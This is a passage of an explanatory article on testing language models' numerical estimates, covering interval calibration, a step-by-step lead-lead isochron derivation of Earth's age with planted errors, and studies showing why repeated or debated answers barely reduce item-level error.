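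3. The tester sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and picks the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the target is 80% and nine questions gave −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth number is 2.
4. The tester widens every new interval by this amount at both ends. An interval from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷.

This works because, if a new question is of the same sort as the nine old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old miss, in which case the widened interval contains the answer.

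In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for all three models. It also lowered the average Winkler score of the 99% intervals by 59%, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 54%), so fewer misses reduced the score by more than the extra width raised it. But the correction adds no information about any particular question, so it widens good intervals as much as bad ones.

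The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new questions resemble the calibration questions. A model's intervals for physical constants might need no widening, for example, but calibrating on those constants would not show how much to widen its interval for the number of patients at a planned clinic. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so coverage can be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones.

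The model's settings also have to stay the same between calibration and testing. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, applied the method to multiple-choice questions, where it produces a set of options instead of an interval. They used eight small models and aimed for 90% coverage. On one difficult test, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched. With the same models and type of question, it fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst when they calibrated at a different temperature or with the model's internal numbers stored at a different precision.

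### Newer models are still overconfident

The models tested in FermiEval are now old and were small even at the time. Two studies from April 2026 tested much stronger models, and both found coverage well below the target.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. They calculated the answers from raw data so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the questions may partly explain these low rates. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with "a 95% confidence interval". A statistician might take that to mean the small sampling error of a large survey rather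 than their own uncertainty about the answer.

Conformal prediction brought most of these intervals close to 95% coverage, while typically making them 4 to 10 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold expansion, but their formula extends the interval two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each combination of model and subject, so the method can't be used in a subject where no answers are known.

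Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, found higher coverage on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search an archive of news articles published before the outcomes. None of the eleven reached the 90% target, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79.1%, Grok 4 76.4% and GPT-5.4 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Three models tested at several confidence levels widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not by enough.

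Coverage in that study varied with the size of the true value. It was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. This may be because questions with large answers tend to be harder. Either way, a single coverage figure can hide big differences between types of question.

A wide interval can still miss the reference value, so telling a model to give wider intervals is not enough. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted ranges for how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, yet GPT-5's ranges contained the true value 15.4% of the time and Claude's 39.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges chosen at random.

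A tester can also fix the width of the interval and ask the model how likely that interval is to contain the answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had eleven models estimate the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real probability calculated from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For wider margins, the stated probabilities tended to be too low. Across all the margins, the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gave an average probability of 53.5%, close to the real average of 54.2%.

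Models can also be fairly well calibrated about single answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 for a human tester. The questions differed from those in the interval studies, so the results aren't directly comparable. Anyone who plans to use a model's intervals should measure their coverage rather than assume that good calibration on single answers carries over.

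## What does a step-by-step calculation of Earth's age reveal?

A model that has memorised "4.54 billion years" passes a recall check even if it can't reproduce how geologists calculated the number. A derivation check requires the model to calculate the age step by step, and the written steps can show where it made an error. Patterson's 1956 method is a convenient example because it needs only one equation and a few inputs.

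### The lead-lead isochron

Uranium-238 decays into lead-206, and uranium-235 decays much faster into lead-207. Suppose a meteorite formed t years ago and now contains N atoms of one of these uranium isotopes, which decays at a rate λ. It started with N × e^(λt) atoms, so N × (e^(λt) − 1) of them have since turned into lead.

Geologists measure both kinds of lead relative to lead-204, which no radioactive decay produces. They then plot lead-207 against lead-206. Meteorites with more uranium have moved further from the shared original lead, but all in the same direction, so Patterson's five lie on a straight line, which geologists call an isochron (from the Greek for "equal time"). Its slope is the growth in lead-207 divided by the growth in lead-206:

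slope = (1/137.88) × (e^(λ235·t) − 1) / (e^(λ238·t) − 1)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the age in years.
- λ235 is the decay constant of uranium-235, 9.8485 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. It is the probability that an atom decays in a given year, and it equals ln 2 divided by the half-life of 704 million years.
- λ238 is the decay constant of uranium-238, 1.55125 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, which corresponds to a half-life of 4.47 billion years.
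- 137.88 is the number of uranium-238 atoms for every atom of uranium-235 today.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The amount of uranium in each meteorite has dropped out of the equation, so geologists only have to measure lead. An age of 4.55 billion years gives

e^(λ235·t) − 1 = e^4.4811 − 1 = 87.33

e^(λ238·t) − 1 = e^0.7058 − 1 = 1.0255

slope = 87.33 / (137.88 × 1.0255) = 0.618

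In practice, the geologist knows the slope and wants the age. The equation can't be rearranged to isolate t, so the geologist has to try values until one fits. *Measuring the Age of the Earth* (Touran, 2014) does this with a short Python program, which calculates an age of 4.51 billion years from a slope of 0.602459.

It is also easy to do by hand. Patterson lists a lead-206 ratio of 50.28 and a lead-207 ratio of 34.86 for a stone meteorite from Nuevo Laredo in Mexico. For the iron meteorite from Canyon Diablo in Arizona the ratios are 9.46 and 10.34. The line through these two points has a slope of

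(34.86 − 10.34) / (50.28 − 9.46) = 24.52 / 40.82 = 0.601

Ages of 4.50 and 4.55 billion years give slopes of 0.597 and 0.618. The measured slope is about a fifth of the way from 0.597 to 0.618, so the age is about 4.51 billion years.

The correct answer to this exercise is therefore 4.51 billion years. If a model works through these ratios and gets 4.54, it has either made a mistake or adjusted a step to match the age it had memorized.

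### What happens when an input is wrong

We can plant errors in the calculation and solve it again to see which mistakes a comparison with the reference value would catch. The table starts from a slope of 0.6176, which correctly gives 4.550 billion years. The last column shows whether the result is within 1% of the reference value of 4.54 billion years.

| Planted error | Calculated age (billion years) | Change | Passes at 1%? |
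|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1% too high | 4.564 | +0.3% | yes |
| λ235 1% too high | 4.485 | −1.4% | no |
| λ238 1% too high | 4.570 | +0.4% | yes |
| λ235 1% and λ238 3.3% too high | 4.550 | 0.0% | yes |
| "− 1" missing from the top of the fraction | 4.533 | −0.4% | yes |
| "− 1" missing from top and bottom | 5.36 | +18% | no |
| Slope ten times too high | 7.70 | +69% | no |
| Base-10 logarithm used for both decay constants | 10.5 | +130% | no |
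| λ235 and λ238 swapped | no solution | | no |

Near 4.55 billion years, a 1% error in the slope changes the calculated age by only about 14 million years, or 0.3%. An error in λ235 matters more because uranium-235 has gone through about 6.5 half-lives since the meteorites formed, and the effect of a small error in the decay rate builds up over that time.

The equation contains the two decay constants only in the products λ235·t and λ238·t, so if both constants are 1% too high, the calculated age must be 1% too low. The separate effects of the two errors, −1.4% and +0.4%, do add up to −1%. A tester can use this rule to check a model's error analysis.

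By the same sensitivities, the uncertainty of about 0.3% in λ235 shifts the age by roughly 18 million years, and the uncertainty of about 0.2% in λ238 shifts it by roughly 4 million. The figure of 137.88 is not exact either. *238U/235U variations in meteorites* (2010) reports ratios from 137.409 to 137.885 in the oldest solids of a single meteorite. Using the lowest value instead of the highest reduces the calculated age by about 5 million years. That difference is negligible for an age of 4.54 billion years with an uncertainty of 1%, but it matters when dating the first solids to 4.567 billion years.

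One error in the table is especially hard for a tester to catch. If the model forgets the "− 1" in the numerator, it gets 4.533 billion years, which is closer to 4.54 than the correct formula's result of 4.550. The term e^(λ235·t) is about 88 at this age, so subtracting 1 hardly changes it. For a sample 100 million years old, the same mistake would ruin the result.

### How errors cancel

In the fourth row of the table, two wrong inputs produce a correct result. Raising λ235 by 1% lowers the age by 65 million years, and raising λ238 by 3.3% increases it by about the same amount. A tester who looks only at the final answer would conclude that the model can reproduce both decay constants correctly.

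Something similar seems to have happened to Patterson. He used 9.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ for λ235 and 1.537 × 10⁻¹⁰ for λ238, which are 1.3% and 0.9% below the current values. The low λ235 made his age about 86 million years too high, and the low λ238 reduced that error by about 19 million. Nave notes in *Pb-Pb Isochron Dating*, a page on the reference site HyperPhysics, that Patterson's 4.55 billion years becomes 4.48 billion with the revised constants. The equation above gives the same figure.

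But 4.48 billion years is too low, since other meteorites are between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years old, according to the USGS. Another error, most likely in the lead measurements, must have lowered Patterson's age by almost as much as the old constants raised it. Patterson allowed for both sources of error and estimated that they contributed about equally to his margin of 0.07 billion years, but it was partly luck that his result came within 0.2% of the modern one.

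Language models make cancelling errors often enough that researchers have given them a category. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts correct answers with faulty reasoning by what went wrong. One category includes pairs of independent errors that cancel, such as two wrong minus signs. Another is numerical coincidence. In the paper's example, a model analyses a game incorrectly and derives the wrong rule for which numbers win. Its count of winning numbers is still correct, because the wrong rule and the right one fit the same number of values in the question's range.

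### How errors add up over several steps

Many estimates are simpler than the isochron and just multiply or divide several quantities, some of them squared or cubed. For such a product,

Q = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × x₃^a₃ …

the log error of Q is the sum of the log errors of the inputs, each multiplied by its exponent:

log error of Q = a₁ × (log error of x₁) + a₂ × (log error of x₂) + …

Earth's mass, for example, equals gR²/G, where g is the gravitational acceleration at the surface, R is Earth's radius and G is the gravitational constant. The exponents are 1, 2 and −1. If a model uses a radius that is 5% too high, the radius's log error of 0.021 adds 0.042 to the log error of the mass, making the mass about 10% too high. If the model's value for G is also 10% too high, it contributes −0.041, and the two errors almost cancel. If the model uses Earth's diameter instead of its radius, the calculated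 mass is four times the correct value.

The rule still works approximately for small errors in the isochron equation, even though the equation is not a product of powers. The sensitivities replace the exponents: 0.32 for the slope, −1.44 for λ235 and 0.44 for λ238.

Errors grow with the number of steps. Suppose a model multiplies k quantities, each with a typical log error of s. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the typical log error of the product is s × √k rather than s × k. With nine quantities that are each typically off by a factor of two (s = 0.30), the product is typically off by a factor of eight. But if the model overestimates all nine by a factor of two, no errors cancel and the product is 512 times too high.

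Partial cancellation slows the growth of the error, but it also makes a correct result less informative. If a model multiplies four quantities after randomly doubling or halving each one, it doubles two and halves two in 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations. The product is then exactly right, so the model gets the correct answer 37.5% of the time even though every input is wrong by a factor of two.

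Comparing the final result with a reference value works best for catching large errors that nothing else offsets. If a model enters half-lives in millions of years and reads the answer as billions, it gets 4,550 billion years, which is obviously wrong. Errors of a power of ten are usually just as obvious. The isochron is a partial exception because the age depends roughly on the logarithm of the slope, so a slope ten times too high raises the age by only 69%, which would pass a tolerance of a factor of two. The comparison is worst at catching small input errors that hardly affect the result, such as a 1% error in λ238. These errors matter when the user reuses the input from the model's working elsewhere.

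### Checking the steps as well as the result

The easiest way to find errors that cancel out is to compare each input with its reference value. In the example with two wrong decay constants, the model would have written 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁰ for λ238, and the tester could see that this is 3.3% too high. Other checks work even without a reference value for the step.

The exponent λt has to be a pure number, so if λ is per year, t must be in years. Software can check this automatically. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the analysis of a physical problem. Before calculating anything, the system compares the dimensions of each quantity (such as length, mass and time) with a table of 247 quantities compiled from the literature. A units check would catch a half-life in the wrong unit, but not swapped decay constants, which are both per year,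 or a missing factor of 137.88, which has no unit.

Leaving out the "− 1" in the numerator makes no noticeable difference at 4.55 billion years, but the error is easy to see for a very young sample. When t is small, e^(λt) − 1 is almost equal to λt, so the slope should approach λ235 / (137.88 × λ238) = 0.046 as the age approaches zero. Without the "− 1", the slope grows without limit.

Models may need prompting to try this. Lu, Jin and colleagues write in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2026) that models can analyse a special case when told to, but are poor at finding useful ones unprompted. In *PhySense* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues gave seven models 380 problems that a physicist can solve quickly from a principle such as symmetry or dimensional analysis. One problem concerns the voltages in a grid of 25 points connected by resistors. A mirror symmetry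 gives the answer immediately, whereas the direct method requires solving for 22 unknown voltages. The models often missed such shortcuts, and the reasoning models wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem where a physicist would need about 100. These models are now old and current ones may do better, but a tester can easily name the limiting cases that the model should check.

The tester or the model substitutes the calculated age back into the equation and checks whether it gives the original slope. This catches mistakes in solving for t, but not a wrong equation or constant, because the same error affects both the original calculation and the check.

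Uranium-235 and uranium-238 each provide a separate clock. Physics Today's *time to reset isotopic clocks* explains that the two clocks should give the same age, so geologists can check one against the other. This check also exposes the errors that cancelled in our example. An imaginary mineral formed 4.55 billion years ago without any lead. With λ235 1% too high, its uranium-235 age is 4.55/1.01 = 4.50 billion years. With λ238 3.3% too high, its uranium-238 age is 4.55/1.033 = 4.40 billion years. These ages differ by 100 million years, although the same two constants together gave a correct lead-lead age.

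Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, considers a genuinely different method the best independent check. Asking the same model again is the weakest, since both answers come from the same training and share its biases. Engelhardt also warns that independent checks make undetected errors less likely but don't rule them out, and that a model should never be the only judge of whether its own work has passed.

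### What running code can and can't establish

A model can write its calculation as a computer program, which removes most arithmetic mistakes and makes the formula and constants easy to inspect. The program can still run without errors if the physics in it is wrong.

Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar (2026), in *Infinite Problem Generator*, used code to produce 1,335 mechanics problems with solutions. Their system stores each physics formula as a small Python function, and a model combines these functions into a solution. The system accepts the solution only if the code runs without error and produces a finite number with a sensible sign and size (a time must be positive, for example). A calculation with swapped decay constants would fail such a test because no positive age then solves the equation, but the wrong ages from 4.485 to 4.570 billion years in the table would all pass.

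*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) looked for errors of this kind in simulation programs written by models. It identified 59 programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that solved a different problem from the one they were supposed to solve. Of these, 33 had wrong boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region, and 18 had wrong coefficients. Some of the faulty programs still produced results with small numerical errors, so checking only the results might have missed them. The automatic checker also made mistakes, such as rejecting a program for an elastic bar because the model had rewritten the problem in an equivalent form that the checker didn't recognise.

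Checks can also run while the model is still reasoning. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), software tests individual claims numerically or symbolically and sends any error back to the model to fix. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and doesn't need a second language model. The limits are much the same as for code. A local check can't show whether the solution starts from valid premises or addresses the right problem, and it may reject a claim that holds only under the question's special assumptions. In the isochron calculation, such a check would confirm both 0.98485 × 4.55 = 4.481 and 0.99470 × 4.55 = 4.526, although the second equation uses a decay constant that is 1% too high.

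### Can another model find the faulty step?

Someone without time to read every derivation might ask a second model to do it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), using 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered 79 questions in numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. That count is somewhat uncertain, because human and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases.

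Eight models then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without the reference answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. When the researchers supplied the reference answer and said it was correct, the models caught more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, an increase of 30 percentage points. The reference answer brought no detectable improvement for the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. The share of these that the models caught fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3).

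In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of these models solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error fell by 66 percentage points, even though the reasoning had not changed. The models were evidently judging the steps partly by whether the final answer matched the one they had been told was correct. A tester who uses a model to look for cancelled errors should therefore also have it read the derivation without the reference answer.

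### Tests on dating problems

No published study appears to have tested language models on radiometric dating, so we don't know how often they make the mistakes in the table. The physics studies above suggest that some correct ages would come with faulty steps, but we can't estimate how many from those studies.

The closest study concerns the Moon. *Verifiably grounded machine interpretation of lunar geology* (2026) tested models that estimate the age of the lunar surface from images, a task geologists do largely by counting craters. The models' estimates drifted towards the typical age of the maria, the Moon's dark lava plains, regardless of the local evidence. The image data that reached the language part of the system contained the information needed for dating, but the system didn't turn it into a correct age. Its apparent skill at dating came mostly from a memorised map of regional ages.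 Such a model can do well on surfaces of typical age but fail on unusually young or old ones.

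## Does knowing Earth's age show that less familiar numbers are right?

A model can memorise Earth's age, as it can the typical age of the lunar surface. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and museum websites all give Earth's age, so it appears many times in the training data. Most numbers that people ask for appear far less often, and many don't appear at all.

### How often a fact appears in training text

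Some subjects get far more attention than others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Predictable Confabulations*, using a database that sorts scholarly works into 65,026 concepts. The number of works per concept roughly follows Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common concept appears about k^z times less often than the most common one. They estimated z at 1.23, which makes the tenth concept 17 times rarer than the first and the thousandth about 4,900 times rarer. If the rule held to the end of the list, the last concept would be about 830,000 times rarer.

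To find out how this affects recall, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics had millions of publications and the narrowest had fewer than 50. Software compared the title, authors, year and other details of each reference with databases and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the scores fitted this equation:

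score = σ(a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ S + c)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. On average, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. Ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in three of the four model families. Together the two variables explained 60% of the variation in scores. The experiment tested references rather than numbers, but Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kandpal and others, who found that accuracy on ordinary questions rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject.

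Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts overlap and interfere. In their account, a fact that appears often leaves a signal strong enough to stand out, and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked when models learn and forget facts during training. It found that frequency alone doesn't determine the outcome, and that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

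### Tests with obscure facts

A correct answer for Earth's age is little evidence that a model knows less familiar facts. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% correctly in 2024 and o1-preview answered 42.7%. Both models would almost certainly have given Earth's age correctly, so that question could not have distinguished them.

About 15% of the answers in SimpleQA are numbers and another 33% are dates. The later version, *SimpleQA Verified*, includes questions about the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 (2,111,578) and the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi (33.77 degrees). The table shows how three models from 2025 did on its 1,000 questions without a search engine.

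| Model | Correct | Wrong | No clear answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |

For both tests, the researchers chose questions that some models had missed, so these figures don't mean that the models get half of all facts wrong. The scores measure how models do on hard, obscure facts, whereas Earth's age is an easy, famous one.

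The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide for someone who relies on the numbers. Claude Opus 4 gave the fewest correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a chosen penalty for each wrong one and gives nothing for declining to answer. With a penalty of two points, Claude Opus 4 scores 19.2 − 2 × 16.3 = −13 per hundred questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.3 − 2 × 43.6 = −32, which reverses their ranking by accuracy.

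*AA-Omniscience* (2025) applies this idea by scoring a wrong guess lower than an admission of ignorance. Its 6,000 questions cover six fields, including law, health and science. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes one that asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on an updated version of the test and GPT-6.2 Astra had the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

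A highly accurate model can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of Arabic-focused models, compares those models with three frontier models on *SimpleQA Verified*. When two of the frontier models couldn't give the correct answer, they nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining. The developers' own models declined far more often. The developers had an interest in finding this, but other tests also show large differences between models. In *HalluHard* (2026), turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode made it decline more questions about little-known artworks and research papers, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer with reasoning.

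A model can also fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of hard questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training. A wrong answer probably means that the model was trained on the fact but didn't retain it or couldn't retrieve it. The remedy for any published number is to let the model search. With search tools, the models in *SimpleQA Verified* answered nearly every question correctly.

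### 2.5 million answers to Fermi problems

When nobody has published a number, a model can't look it up and has to estimate it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026) tested how well models do this and whether asking repeatedly helps. They used realFP, Kalyan and colleagues' collection of Fermi problems, which includes the school's weekly water use. Of its 557 test questions, 529 have positive numbers as answers. Half of these answers lie between about 60 and about 40 million, and the full range is 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰.

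Fifteen publicly downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave a total of 2.51 million answers. Most models answered each question about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič counted an answer as having the right order of magnitude if it was within a factor of about 3.2 of the reference answer (a log error between −0.5 and 0.5). Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of individual answers met this standard, and 30% to 63% were wrong by more than a factor of 100.

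People usually ask a model the same question many times so that errors in different directions cancel. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging N answers divides the typical error by √N, so averaging thirty answers would reduce it by 82%. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the logarithms of thirty answers, the error fell by a median of 1.7%, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%.

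### Why averaging hardly helps

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain this by splitting the log error of each answer into three parts:

log error = overall bias + item-level error + random residual

- The overall bias is the model's average log error across all questions.
- The item-level error is the difference between the model's average log error on one question and its overall bias. It stays the same however often the tester asks that question.
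- The random residual is whatever remains, and it varies from one answer to the next.

Averaging repeated answers reduces only the residual. An invented example with three questions, each asked three times, shows the effect:

| Question | Log errors of three answers | Average | Overall bias | Item-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1, +1.5, +1.9 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| B | −1.3, −0.9, −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
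| C | −0.1, +0.3, +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

If the true answer to question A is 1,000, the model's three answers are about 12,600, 31,600 and 79,400. Averaging their logarithms gives 31,600, which is 32 times the true answer. The residuals on each question are −0.4, 0 and +0.4, so they already cancel and further answers couldn't improve the average.

The nine single answers have an average absolute log error of 0.92. Averaging the answers to each question reduces this to (1.5 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.90, a drop of only 2.4%. The whole reduction comes from question C, where the answers fall on both sides of the true value. On questions A and B, all the answers err in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't change the average error.

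The item-level share, written ρ, measures how much of the variation in errors comes from differences between questions:

ρ = A / (A + B)

Here A is the variance of the item-level errors and B is the average variance of the residuals. In the example, A = (1.2² + 1.2² + 0²) / 3 = 0.96 and B = (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.107, so ρ = 0.90. The median ρ for the fifteen models was 0.906.

The average of N answers has an expected squared error of bias² + A + B/N. More answers shrink the last term and leave the other two untouched. Another way to express this is the number of truly independent answers that N repeated ones are worth:

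N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10

Thirty answers from the same model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the residuals of different answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated, but the answers scattered around the wrong value. If they had scattered around the correct value, combining thirty of them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

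Averaging helps more when the residuals make up a larger share of the error. The same models also answered the Science Olympiad questions that FermiEval uses, and fourteen of the models answered 15 questions about how many objects were in a container.

| Question set | Questions | Single answers with the right order of magnitude | Median item-level share | Median error reduction from 30 answers | Largest reduction |
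|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 529 | 12–34% | 0.906 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Science Olympiad | 500 | 15–46% | 0.887 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Objects in containers | 15 | 3–67% | 0.763 | 2.1% | 21.7% |

The 21.7% reduction came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its item-level share on the container questions was only 0.19, so most of its error was random and could be removed by averaging. This result is imprecise because there were only 15 questions.

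Item-level error also explains why a correct age for Earth is such weak evidence that other estimates are right. A model that has memorised the age has a combined bias and item-level error close to zero on that question. Every other question has its own item-level error, which the tester can't measure without knowing the true answer.

### The pull towards a million

Part of the item-level error is systematic. All fifteen models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The turning point varied between models, with a median of 10^6.3, or about 2 million. On average, every model overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion.

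Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line to each model's log errors. For gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the fifteen, the line is

log error = −0.254 × (log₁₀ of the true value − 6.1)

For a true value of 100, this gives a log error of +1.04, so a typical estimate is about 11 times the true value. For a true value of a trillion, the log error is −1.50, so a typical estimate is about 1/32 of the true value. For Earth's age in years, it would be −0.90, or an estimate of about 570 million years. A model that has memorised 4.54 billion years avoids this error, so the recall check doesn't show how strong the pull is for other numbers.

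People show the same tendency when they judge sizes. Staying near typical values can be reasonable for someone who knows little about a quantity, because an extreme guess can be extremely wrong. Users can't correct a model's tendency just by raising its large estimates, since they can't tell which ones are large because the model overestimated an ordinary quantity. When Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated the best straight-line correction from questions with known answers, it moved the estimates further towards the middle.

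This correction removed most of the overall bias. Together with averaging, it reduced the error by a median of 4.3%, compared with 1.5% for averaging alone. But it left the item-level error essentially unchanged. The pull towards the middle accounts for only 17% of that error in the median model, and the rest is specific to individual questions.

### Asking several models and letting them debate

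If one model keeps making the same error, asking a different model helps a little. Five models of similar accuracy, combined into one team, had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of the five. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 combinations of models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of gpt-oss-20b. A user would do better to pick the most accurate model than to average it with weaker ones.

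Combining models helps so little because they tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the pull towards the middle, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. The correlation was barely higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. For single answers from different models, it was 0.59, so by the formula above, thirty such answers are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59) = 1.7 independent ones.

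The models may share these errors because they learned from similar text, or because some questions mislead any reader. Errors in the answer key would look the same, because every model that answered correctly would appear to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 questions, or 5.5% of the set, on which the models agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of more than about 30. They could independently check the answers to only four, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key explain little of it.

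Debate reduced error only slightly more than averaging did. In groups of five copies of the same model, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own, twice. The spread of the answers shrank by 93%, but the item-level error stayed at 2.64 powers of ten, a factor of about 440. Averaging the five original answers gave an error 1.3% below that of a single answer. Debate gave an error 2.1% below it, but required generating fifteen times as much text as a single answer.

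Copies that reread only their own answers improved about as much as those that saw the others' answers, but their answers spread further apart. Seeing other answers therefore produced agreement, while the small gain in accuracy came from having another attempt. In 22.5% of the groups, a software fault showed at least one copy a wrongly transcribed answer, but excluding those groups did not change the result.

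### What agreement between answers can show

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a better sign that they are right for some questions than for others. On SimpleQA, answers that a model repeated often were more likely to be right. A model that hasn't stored a person's date of birth has thousands of dates to choose from, so its guesses will probably differ. But on a Fermi problem, a model can make the same wrong assumption every time and get the same wrong number.

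A model's answers to the same realFP question can agree with each other and still be wrong. For five of the fifteen models, at least three answers in a group of five were practically identical on half or more of the questions. These models had the right order of magnitude only 17% to 28% of the time. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, showed this agreement on the largest share of questions, and averaging thirty of its answers did not improve its estimates.

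The amount of agreement also depends on the temperature setting. In a separate experiment with four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the spread of their answers more than four times as wide but changed the error of the averaged answer by about 1% at most. A tester could therefore make the same model look confident or uncertain without noticeably changing the accuracy of its estimates.

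Disagreement between repeated answers is easier to interpret than agreement. If the answers range from 10,000 to a million, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true value is. A narrow range shows only that the residuals are small, so it doesn't limit how large the error could be. Agreement between different models is somewhat stronger evidence, since their errors are less related than those of a single model. Such agreement may be most useful for finding faulty answer keys, as the 29 suspicious questions show.

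### Do these results apply to stronger models?

One objection is that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models under poor conditions. Eleven of the fifteen had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. They also instructed the models to write the final number before the explanation, so the explanation could not improve the number. Fortuna and Bertalanič acknowledge that they did not test frontier or reasoning models.

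The accuracy figures should therefore not be applied to current frontier models. Even among the fifteen models, the better ones had less of the problem on some questions. On the Science Olympiad set, gpt-oss-20b gave the right order of magnitude 46% of the time and had an item-level share of 0.70. The pull towards the middle was almost absent in that model and in Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters).

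Working before answering doesn't always help, though. In one variation, five of the models first listed the quantities to multiply, and a calculator then computed the product. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had chosen bad factors, so correct arithmetic didn't help. A frontier model would presumably choose better factors, but this experiment can't show how much better.

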